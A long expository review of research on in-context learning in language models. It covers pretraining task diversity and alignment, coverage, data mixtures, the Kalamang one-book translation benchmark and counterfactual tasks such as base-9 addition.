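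The theory has the same gap. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) notes that a leading proof that transformers learn functions well from a prompt assumes pretraining data matched to the target tasks, and says the reasons for their success remain unsettled even for simple functions. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), earlier experiments show that capable transformers follow the ideal predictor on individual families and mixtures, but depart from it outside the families they trained on. In the experiments above, these departures ranged from erratic curves to successful combinations, so users can't predict from the ideal predictor alone how a model will handle a new kind of task.

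## How many pretraining tasks, and how well they match the test

In the function-family experiments, nearly every training sequence used a new function, but real pretraining data repeats some tasks many times and leaves out most possible ones. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many different tasks a model must be trained on before it can learn others from its prompt.

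They used linear regression with eight coefficients. A task is one list of coefficients, w, and a prompt contains up to 16 examples of the form y = w·x + noise, with noise variance σ² = 0.25. They drew M tasks at random from a normal distribution and pretrained a small transformer on sequences that each used one of those tasks. They tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

### Two ideal predictors

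If the M pretraining tasks are the only ones that exist, the best estimate of w is an average of them, weighted by how well each fits the examples, as in the ideal predictor for function families:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

If w can be any list of coefficients from the normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here each row of X is an example input, y lists the observed values, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty that pulls the weights slightly towards zero. The penalty has less effect as the number of examples grows.

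The two can differ greatly. Suppose each task has a single coefficient w, and the only pretraining tasks are w = 1 and w = −1. The new task is w = 0.5, with examples (1, 0.5) and (2, 1).

| | Two-task predictor | Ridge regression | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of w after one example | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Estimate of w after both examples | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Prediction for x = 3 | 3.00 | 1.43 | 1.5 |

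The squared errors add up to 1.25 for w = 1 and 11.25 for w = −1, which gives odds of e²⁰, or about 485 million to one, in favour of w = 1. The second example therefore makes the two-task predictor assign a higher probability to a wrong answer. On a pretraining task, the two-task predictor does better than ridge regression. If the task is w = 1 and noise changes the two values to 1.1 and 1.9, it still estimates 1.00, while ridge regression estimates 0.93.

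### The threshold

With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer's predictions closely matched those of the first predictor, so it did very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved gradually towards those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the ideal predictor for its training data did.

To find the turning point, Raventós and colleagues added training sequences without adding tasks. The extra training moved the model away from ridge regression with up to 16,384 tasks, and closer to it with 32,768 or more. In the standard run of 128 million sequences, each of 32,768 tasks appeared about 3,900 times. The model still didn't specialise in those tasks, although it could have lowered its training loss further by doing so.

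Several things move the threshold:

- **Number of coefficients.** It rose from about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 coefficients to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. This is slow growth, since the number of tasks needed to cover all directions rises exponentially.
- **Model size.** A transformer with half as many layers had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger model can store more tasks. Widening the standard model had no effect.
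- **Weight decay.** This training penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, but it also made predictions worse.

Training the smaller model four times as long did not change its threshold, so too little training is an unlikely explanation. Blurred memory of the pretraining tasks doesn't fully explain the result either. Raventós and colleagues built a version of the first predictor that blurs each pretraining task into a cloud of similar tasks, and the transformer beat it on new tasks even when the amount of blur was the best possible.

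Below the threshold, the smaller model first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it as training continued. The training time it took to get closest grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Longer pretraining on few distinct tasks can therefore make a model worse at learning new ones from a prompt.

However, the test tasks in this experiment were new only in that they were separate draws from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks. Their coefficients varied equally in every direction.

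### Test tasks from a different distribution

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, removed that restriction. They describe the pretraining and test tasks by two covariance matrices, C_train and C_test, which specify how much the coefficients vary in each direction. For a simplified model, they derive the error on test tasks:

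error = e + (1/d) tr(C_test K)

Here d is the number of coefficients, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term e depends on the overall size of the test tasks but not on their directions. The matrix K depends on C_train, the noise, the prompt length and the amount of pretraining data. K is largest in the directions where the pretraining tasks varied least, so errors are largest when test tasks vary mostly in those directions.

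Letey and colleagues use the inverse of C_train as a simple analogy for K. Suppose there are two coefficients, with pretraining variances of 1.8 and 0.2. If the test tasks have the same variances, the second term is 1. If all their variance is in the first coefficient, the term falls to 0.56, and if it is all in the second, the term rises to 5.

In the full formula, adding pretraining tasks steadily reduced the error when the test distribution matched the pretraining distribution. When the test tasks varied only in directions that were weak in pretraining, adding tasks could raise the error. Raventós and colleagues could not have seen this effect in their experiment, because their tasks had no weak directions.

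When there were few pretraining tasks, concentrating them more in the strong directions than the test tasks were sometimes worked better than matching the test distribution. Too much concentration hurt performance, and the advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew.

The derivation assumes linear attention, normally distributed inputs and tasks, and a limit in which the number of coefficients, the prompt length and the amount of data all grow together. Letey and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on tasks with 20 coefficients. Their alignment measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the transformer's errors. The much simpler measure based on the inverse of C_train reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power in that test came from identifying the weak directions.

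The inputs can also differ between pretraining and test. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single attention layer that answers a query by averaging the values in the prompt, giving more weight to those whose inputs it identifies as matching the query. The analysis assumes noise-free linear tasks and inputs from a fixed set of perpendicular vectors. If the test inputs are perpendicular to all the training inputs, the layer can't identify which examples match and weights them all equally, which is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning on the new inputs corrects this, and can make the model worse or better on the original inputs, depending on how the two sets are related.

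### Rare tasks in pretraining

A developer who doesn't know what the test tasks will be could include more unusual tasks in pretraining. Azizian and Hasan (2026) study this choice in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* by looking at the tails of the task distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme tasks are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution.

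Their first result concerns task selection, which means identifying the right task from the prompt. After T examples, the error of an ideal predictor is at most about

c · log(1/π(θ*)) / T

plus terms that hardly depend on the pretraining distribution. Here π(θ*) is the density of the pretraining distribution at the true task θ*, and c is a constant. This table compares a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that both have a variance of 1.

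| True task | log(1/π), normal | log(1/π), heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| θ* = 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| θ* = 6 | 18.9 | 7.7 |

The normal distribution is slightly better for the ordinary task, but for the extreme task it needs about two and a half times as many examples to reduce this term to the same level.

The second result concerns generalisation from a limited number of pretraining tasks. Heavier tails weaken the guarantee and increase the number of tasks a model needs, because a few extreme tasks can dominate a small sample. Strong dependence between the values in a sequence, as between words in a text, also weakens the guarantee and increases the number of tasks needed.

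The first result assumes a perfect predictor for the pretraining distribution and a nonzero probability of the true task under that distribution. The second assumes that the tasks are independent draws and that the model's predictions change only gradually when its input changes. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that actual errors follow the same pattern.

In regression experiments, trained transformers followed it. With unlimited pretraining tasks, the normal distribution gave the lowest error when the test tasks were close to its centre, and heavy-tailed distributions did better when the test tasks were far from it. With few pretraining tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage. In another experiment, on random processes with long memory, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when dependence was strong and barely changed it when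 dependence was weak.

Azizian and Hasan also note that later studies found very different numbers of tasks to be sufficient in different settings. The figure of roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks from one experiment is therefore not a general requirement.

### Coverage in language models

Nobody can count the tasks in web text, but coverage, the probability a model already gives to the outputs a task needs, offers another way to relate pretraining to later use. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a model's coverage profile as

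Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an output drawn from the data distribution π, and π̂ is the model. Cov_N is the probability of drawing an output that is at least N times as likely under the data distribution as under the model. It measures gaps, so a low value is good. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs in the data:

| Output | Probability in the data | Probability in the model | Ratio |
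|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 100,000 |

Cov₁₀ is 0.4, because B and C both have ratios above 10, and Cov₁₀₀ is 0.1. If only C solves the problem, the chance of getting it at least once in 100 samples is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000. It would take about 690,000 samples to have an even chance and three million to have a 95% chance. B, with a probability of 0.01, turns up in 100 samples 63% of the time.

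This matters for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for this method to succeed. The usual training loss predicts success less reliably. The part of the loss due to the model's errors is the average logarithm of the ratio, about 2.3 in this example. If the probability of C fell to one in a trillion, that average would rise to 3.7, but Cov₁₀₀ would still be 0.1 and 100 samples would be no less useful in practice. In an experiment on finding paths in graphs, the loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

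Next-token training nevertheless tends to produce good coverage. If the model gives a training example a probability N times too low, that example adds at least log N to the model's loss relative to the true distribution, so a model that does this for many examples can't be the best fit to the data. Chen and colleagues show that coverage can therefore improve faster than the loss and, unlike the loss, need not get worse as outputs get longer. The main proof assumes that some model of the chosen type matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit. Prompts must also have the same distribution in pretraining and later use, and the data must already contain good answers to the task.

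Low coverage is a much greater obstacle to reinforcement learning than to fine-tuning on correct outputs. With eight attempts per problem, a model would produce output C in about one group out of 125,000 and would learn nothing about it from the others, whereas fine-tuning supplies C directly. Chen and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning as another case of fitting data, so the theory can describe coverage after fine-tuning, but it doesn't require high coverage beforehand. They also say that the minimum requirements for reinforcement learning are unknown.

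The profile can also be too strict, because it applies to complete outputs. A maths problem may have thousands of acceptable written solutions that all end in the same number, and each can be very unlikely even when their combined probability is high. The theory also doesn't explain how demonstrations help. Adding them changes x, which changes every probability in the table.

### Text that supports in-context learning

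Coverage concerns which outputs a model can produce. Whether the model learns from its prompt also depends on patterns within the pretraining text. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of phrases in the same passage with a similar template, such as "sales rose in March" and, a few lines later, "profits fell in June". These pairs resemble demonstrations in a prompt, although nobody wrote them for that purpose.

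To find them, the researchers trained GPT-2 for one step on earlier phrases and measured how much more probable this made the last token of a later phrase:

strength = log p_after(token | context) − log p_before(token | context)

The researchers replaced that last token with a random one in the strongest pairs, then continued pretraining GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text. With 64 to 128 demonstrations, the models' margin of accuracy over guessing was 51% smaller than after training on clean text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced the margin by 1.5%. Exact repetition explains only part of the effect, since the margin still fell by 38% when the researchers left repeated phrases intact.

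Removing parallel structures from the pretraining text hurt the models' ability to learn a task from a prompt, but not their ability to learn it through fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 128 examples per task, the largest model scored 62.4% when parallel structures had been removed and 62.1% when random tokens had been removed instead.

The experiment used small models and nine simple tasks, and all of the models had already been pretrained on normal text. Replacing predictable tokens with random ones also trains a model not to rely on earlier patterns. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can remove in-context learning, but not that a new model could never acquire it without parallel structures.

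Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, added text instead of damaging it. Their test defines word endings and asks for a combination that the prompt doesn't contain:

```
small nub = nub-pe        big trel = trel-so
one fos = fos-ti          many kip = kip-ru
small one fip = fip-pe-ti
small many dov = dov-pe-ru
big one lat = lat-so-ti
big many gim = ?
```

The right answer is gim-so-ru. A model that copies the ending of the most similar example writes gim-so-ti. Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the right one, and three had no clear preference. Size didn't determine which answer a model preferred, since Pythia with 12 billion weights copied the ending and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion did not.

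Yang and colleagues then continued pretraining SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-weight model that preferred copied answers. In one version, 3% of the text consisted of artificial documents that define endings and then use them to answer questions. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them artificial, the model had almost stopped preferring the copied answer and wrote the right form 56% of the time. By the end of training it was nearly always right and had not become measurably worse on general text. Natural passages that define a term and use it later had no such effect, so the model apparently needed practice at answering questions from definitions.

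LoRA training on the same kind of document brought five larger models to near-perfect scores on this test but didn't reliably improve their scores on other tests of combining rules.

Yang and colleagues used a different kind of exercise, which helped with classification. They had a language model rewrite real documents as short exercises, each containing a definition of a label or rule and a question that depends on it. They then fine-tuned SmolLM2 on these exercises and tested it on classification prompts with made-up class names. Its accuracy was higher than after fine-tuning on the original documents, by 17.6 points on TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type, and by 3.7 to 17.2 points on two other datasets. None of these datasets had been included in the exercises. Accuracy on the word-ending test didn't change, and scores on a set of relational reasoning tasks fell by a few points.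 So fine-tuning can make a model better at following a prompt, but mainly in the way the training examples require.

### Data mixtures and later fine-tuning

Developers also choose how much of the pretraining data is code, web pages and other text. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared 92 open models and found that taking such design choices into account, along with model size and token count, improved predictions of benchmark scores by 3% to 28%. The best compromise between language and programming tasks seemed to be 15% to 25% code. This range is only a rough guide, because it comes from correlations between models that differ in many other ways.

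*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) provides controlled evidence. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which developers mix specialised data into the general text. The researchers trained models of 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens, varied only the specialised data, and then fine-tuned every model in the same way. The table gives the largest model's loss on new examples after fine-tuning.

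| Specialised data in midtraining | Python code | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.174 | 0.942 |
| 20% code | 1.888 | 0.927 |
| 12% mathematics | 2.175 | 0.851 |
| 5% instructions | 2.174 | 0.942 |

Midtraining on specialised data helped when the data matched the later task and otherwise did almost nothing. On Python, it raised the probability the model gave the correct next token by about a third on average. The mathematics mixture also reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model's loss on general web text was 3.018, compared with 3.134 without midtraining. The researchers measured loss rather than correct answers, and did not test prompting.

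They also compared these mixtures with a complete switch to specialised data late in training, and the mixtures gave better results on both the new task and general text. If both code runs continued to the end of the 128 billion tokens, the complete switch included about 45 billion tokens of code and the mixture only 23 billion. But the mixture started after 12.6 billion tokens and the switch after 83 billion, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of mixing from the benefit of starting early. In their other experiments with code, models could benefit from a large share of code if it came early but needed a smaller share if it came late, and increasing the share did not make up for a late start.

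## Translating Kalamang, a language with almost no text online

Developers can add code or mathematics to a pretraining mixture, but most of the world's more than 7,000 languages have very little text to add. Yet over half of all languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, according to *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024). A person can learn a good deal from such books, and a model might be able to do the same if they are put in its prompt.

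In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models could learn to translate Kalamang, a Papuan language that about 130 people speak in eastern Indonesia.

### The benchmark and its score

The model gets a 500-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and, as *Cartridges* (2025) lists them, 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences. It then translates short sentences, 50 in each direction. The grammar mixes explanations with more than a thousand examples like this one, shown here with its abbreviations spelled out:

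```
Kalamang:  bal   se        sor=at        koraru
Gloss:     dog   already   fish=OBJECT   bite
English:   The dog has bitten the fish.
```

The middle line, the gloss, gives the meaning or function of each piece. A learner needs both the words and the grammar, such as the ending that marks the object and the rule that the verb comes last.

The usual score is chrF, which compares the translation with a reference translation letter by letter. For sequences of one to six characters, P is the average share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and R is the average share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. Then

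chrF = 100 · 5PR / (4P + R)

Suppose the reference is "they run" and the model writes "they ran". Ignoring the space, six of seven letters match, as do four of six pairs, three of five triples, two of four sequences of four, one of three sequences of five, and neither sequence of six. The average is 0.49 for both P and R, so chrF is 49. "They jog" is closer in meaning but scores only 29. A chrF of 50 therefore doesn't mean that half the sentences are right. Small differences in chrF also mean little. Aycock and colleagues cite research in which systems had to differ by about three points before 90% of people agreed on which was better.

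Tanzer and colleagues also tested a person who didn't speak Kalamang but had learned from the same materials. Aycock and colleagues consider this baseline somewhat flawed, partly because the person could keep learning from the test sentences.

### From extracts to the whole book

The whole book was too long for the models of 2023, so Tanzer and colleagues used selected parts. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that they reached 45.8 chrF from English into Kalamang. Google then put the entire book into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts a million tokens, and reached 59.1.

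*Testing the Limits* describes this second score as better than the human's, but Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) write in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that neither study's models matched the human. The two descriptions may be based on different measures, since Google also used quality ratings. The same human, who was not fluent in Kalamang, gave those ratings, scoring the model's translations alongside their own.

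*MiniMax-01* (2025), the report on a Chinese long-context model, compares six models from 2024 and early 2025. Each prompt contained the 375 sentence pairs and either half the book, for a total of about 81,000 tokens, or the whole book, for about 133,000. The report scores translations into English with BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, so those scores can't be compared with chrF scores.

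| Model | Into Kalamang (chrF): no book | Half | Whole | Into English (BLEURT): no book | Half | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – | 33.2 | 58.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 | 31.4 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 | 32.0 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 | 33.8 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 30.1 | 53.1 | 32.2 |
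| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 33.7 | 57.1 | 58.0 |

Every model improved greatly with half the book, but adding the second half brought much smaller gains and sometimes losses. Qwen-Long translated into English hardly better with the whole book than with no book. Meta's *Llama 4* page shows a similar pattern for Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 54.0 into Kalamang with half the book and 50.8 with all of it. Its scores into English were 46.4 with half and 46.7 with all.

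### Explanations against example sentences

These results show that the materials help, but not which part of them helps. The prompt includes hundreds of sentence pairs, which also makes it many-shot prompting, so the model might be learning from the examples and ignoring the grammar.

Aycock and colleagues divided the book's roughly 99,000 words into example sentences and word translations, which made up 18%, and explanations, which made up the rest. They then tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on all 100 test sentences. They scored its translations with chrF++, which also counts matching words and pairs of adjacent words, so it is more sensitive to word order.

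| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| No materials | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples as a clean list, without glosses | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Examples as a clean list, with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book did better for translation into Kalamang, scoring 3.6 points higher than the examples alone and 0.7 points higher than the clean list with glosses. The model translated one sentence that means "He has a kidney disease" as "He is sick" when given the examples and as "He/She is not going" when given the explanations.

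Aycock and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage of the whole book to vocabulary. Across 17 prompts, the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English. Vocabulary also helps explain why the book's explanations alone beat an empty prompt, since they mention many Kalamang words in passing.

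There is good evidence that examples and vocabulary matter most, but weaker evidence that grammar adds nothing. A correlation over 17 overlapping prompts could easily miss a small benefit. Adding glosses to the clean list also raised the score for translation into Kalamang by seven points, even though fewer of the test words then appeared in the prompt in their full form. Glosses label the grammatical function of each piece of a word as well as translating it, so grammatical information may explain some of that gain.

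Results for two better-known languages support the main finding. On about 1,000 test sentences per language, the examples alone from Nepali and Guarani grammar books generally worked as well as the whole books or better. Gemini could already translate some Guarani, and the book made its translations from English worse. It scored 26.6 with no materials, 25.8 with the examples and 22.2 with the whole book.

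Grammatical information was more useful for two tasks about grammar. In one, the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a version with its words reordered. In the other, it had to write the gloss. The best prompt for both combined the book's examples with a summary of Kalamang's grammatical features (such as whether it has articles) from the Grambank database. On glossing, this prompt got 46.1% of the pieces right, compared with 45.4% for the examples alone, 40.1% for the whole book and 21.0% for the explanations alone. The 0.7-point gain from adding the summary is very small for a test of 97 sentences, and the book's explanations didn't help even on these tasks.

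### Prompting against fine-tuning

Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on the book's roughly 1,200 example sentences. One was NLLB, a Meta model with 1.3 billion weights that is built only for translation. The others were Gemini 1.5 Flash and, with LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B. All the methods in this table used the same sentences, without glosses:

| Method | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
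| Gemini, all sentences in the prompt | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Gemini, five similar sentences for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Gemini, fine-tuned | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all sentences in the prompt | 7.3 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 18.5 | 23.0 |
| NLLB, fine-tuned | 34.2 | 28.6 |

Prompting clearly beat fine-tuning for Gemini. For Llama, fine-tuning did better at translating into Kalamang and tied with prompting at translating into English. The Llama comparison isn't exact, because the prompted version was instruction-tuned and the fine-tuned one started from the base model. The two methods also worked well together. With the glossed sentences in its prompt, the fine-tuned Llama scored 28.8 into Kalamang and 33.1 into English.

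After an hour of training on one processor, NLLB, a small translation model, came within 0.2 points of Gemini prompted with the whole book when translating into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues emphasise this result and conclude that fine-tuning a small translation model can match a long and expensive prompt. But when they instead prompted Gemini with five similar sentences for each word, about 850 words in total, it beat NLLB by almost five points in both directions. As with classification, whether fine-tuning matches prompting depends on how well the prompt's examples are chosen.

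More data helped both methods. With 400 more sentence pairs, NLLB rose to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English, while Gemini with all the sentences in its prompt rose to 33.4 and 38.5. Gemini did best when it also had the word list. NLLB didn't get the list, so its result doesn't show what fine-tuning could do with all the materials.

Software can also use a grammar to generate artificial sentence pairs for training. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes models trained this way for Kalamang and two other languages. The best Kalamang model learned to put adjectives and nouns in the right English order. However, grammar rules can't always replace dictionary entries. When a word was unknown, the Kalamang model often repeated other words or produced unrelated content. A model for Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland,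 translated the word for "June" as "weeder" because the name comes from a verb meaning "to weed".

### What "unseen" means for Kalamang

Pretraining gives a model almost no coverage of correct Kalamang sentences, but it does cover English, other grammars and their glosses, and Indonesian words that Kalamang has borrowed. This background helps with translation but can also cause errors. In one test sentence, the reference translation treats "Camat" as a person's name, which is also the Indonesian title for a district officer. With the whole book in its prompt, Gemini wrote "The District Officer came to us".

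The test sentences have been online in a Kalamang dictionary and its code repository since November 2020, three years before the benchmark. Aycock and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons, because Gemini did so badly without the book. That makes it unlikely that Gemini had memorised the answers, but it may still have learned some Kalamang in training that becomes useful once a prompt supplies more of the language.

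Later models have had more chances to see the material. MiniMax's developers searched their own pretraining data and found very little related to Kalamang. They suspect that their competitors had more, since those models scored 10 to 20 without the book and theirs scored 6. Some of that difference could also come from the other models guessing better based on Indonesian. The developers also compare models by how much the book raised their scores, and MiniMax-Text-01 leads partly because it started so low. *SIEVE* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, leaves out sample questions to limit further leakage.

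Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing a language. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, disguised Latin and French with methods from cryptography and gave models explanations of the new languages. The models learned from the explanations, but less as the grammar became more complex.

### Grammar and newer reasoning models

Aycock and colleagues told Gemini to put the translation on the first line, before any explanation, so it could not work through the grammar in writing first, as a reasoning model would.

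Petty and colleagues tested GPT-5 and smaller models on pairs of invented languages. The prompt contained a complete formal grammar and no example translations. A rule in such a grammar gives the matching structures in both languages. This one is for English and Japanese:

```
verb phrase → ⟨ verb object , object verb ⟩
open the box → hako wo akemasu
```

GPT-5 translated almost perfectly when the grammar was small or the sentences were short. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar approached several thousand rules, roughly what a human language needs. Verb endings that mark person and number affected accuracy, but changes in word order made almost no difference. The most common errors were picking the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated. Only exact matches counted as correct, and chrF-type scores for the same translations were much higher.

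Petty and colleagues present this as evidence against Aycock and colleagues, and it does show that a strong model can translate from rules alone. But their rules were unambiguous and included the whole vocabulary, whereas linguists write grammars in prose for other linguists. They did not repeat the split of the Kalamang book with GPT-5, so their experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model benefits more from Visser's explanations.

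Models can also use real grammatical rules if someone has already worked out how they apply to each sentence. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated from Xibe, spoken in north-west China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. The researchers used existing collections of grammatically annotated sentences in both languages to build a step-by-step analysis of each test sentence, with blanks for the meanings of words and phrases. The analysis raised chrF by up to 11.9 points compared with a prompt that listed the same rules and dictionary entries without the steps.

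Fine-tuning on completed analyses gave smaller and less consistent improvements. The models learned the format but made mistakes in the content. Pei and colleagues had earlier found that neither grammar rules nor asking the model to reason step by step improved translation of Manchu. These models therefore seem much better at applying a correct analysis than at producing one. The largest model tested had 31 billion weights, so a frontier model might do better.

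In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to use such materials. They trained Qwen3-4B on eleven other languages, with dictionary entries, similar sentences and usually two grammar passages in each prompt. They trained one copy on correct translations and another with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the programming experiments, using chrF as the reward.

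On four Romansh varieties from the training set, fine-tuning on correct translations did best, scoring 60.2 chrF, compared with 51.6 for reinforcement learning and 34.1 for the original model. On languages outside the training set, reinforcement learning did best. From English into Kalamang, it scored 34.6, compared with 28.6 for fine-tuning and 25.6 for the original model. On four other new languages, it averaged 24.8, compared with 4.4 for fine-tuning and 16.5 for the original model. Fine-tuning on correct translations had apparently weakened the model's use of its prompt, as in Malu and colleagues' translation experiments.

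To see which materials mattered, they repeated the reinforcement learning with parts of the prompt missing in both training and testing:

| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Dictionary and sentences | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Dictionary and grammar | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Sentences and grammar | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| No materials | 17.0 | 19.7 |

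Grammar again helped least, even though the model had been rewarded for good translations and could reason before answering. The test put grammar at a disadvantage, because the program chose the two passages by matching strings of text and could easily miss the rule a sentence needed. All these scores are well below those of the much larger models that were given the whole book in 2024.

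## Familiar tasks with changed rules and puzzles made to be new

Kalamang is rare in pretraining data and also hard to translate, so a low score doesn't show which of the two is to blame. To separate them, researchers can take a task that models already do well, keep its logic and change one rule, so that the new version seldom appears in text. Addition in base 9 is an example. It uses only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten:

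```
Base 10      Base 9
   27           27
 + 35         + 35
 ----         ----
   62           63
```

In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63. Adding 7 and 5 makes one nine with three left over, so the last digit is 3 and 1 carries. Then 2 + 3 + 1 makes 6. This is the procedure taught at school, except that it carries at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned the procedure should do about equally well in both bases, while one that has mostly memorized sums will tend to give the base-10 answer, 62.

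### Changed rules and GPT-4

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 pairs of tasks, each with an ordinary task and a version with a changed rule, and tested GPT-4 and three other models on them. The prompt stated the changed rule, and a much easier question checked whether the model had understood it. For addition, the model had to name the next number (in base 9, 20 comes after 18). GPT-4 passed this check 90% of the time in base 9. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on two-digit sums.

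| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Reason step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Reason step by step, with 16 demonstrations | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Most of the 59-point gap between bases 8 and 9 in the first row probably comes from base 9 being rarer in text. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so those appear more often. Difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 did worst in base 9, which lies between bases 8 and 10 and so is unlikely to be much harder than both.

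Demonstrations recovered most of the loss. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy was about 60 points lower in base 9 than in base 10 without demonstrations, and 11.5 points lower with 16. GPT-4 could evidently carry out most of the procedure, but stating the rule wasn't enough to make it do so. Wu and colleagues stress the remaining gap, since the gains were levelling off by 16 demonstrations.

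They also argue that memorised sums protected accuracy in base 10 as the numbers grew longer. From two digits to four, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. This is weak evidence, because a constant chance of error per digit would alone lower base 9 accuracy from 38.6% to about 15%.

In some of the other tasks, the changed rule adds work. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the prompt said that lists start at position 1 instead of 0. Naming a note of a well-known tune in an unusual key can require recalling the note in the usual key and then shifting it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra work may explain part of the drop in accuracy. But accuracy also fell, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when they rewrote 81 logic problems with premises that contradict common sense, even though the deductions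 stayed the same.

### Rare answers and rare numbers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that next-word training would cause such failures. They expected models to do better when the task is common and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has exactly one right answer.

One task was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, although decoding either takes the same steps. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", a fluent sentence with little connection to the input. On Pig Latin, a children's word game, it scored 42% with the usual rules and 23% with a rare variant.

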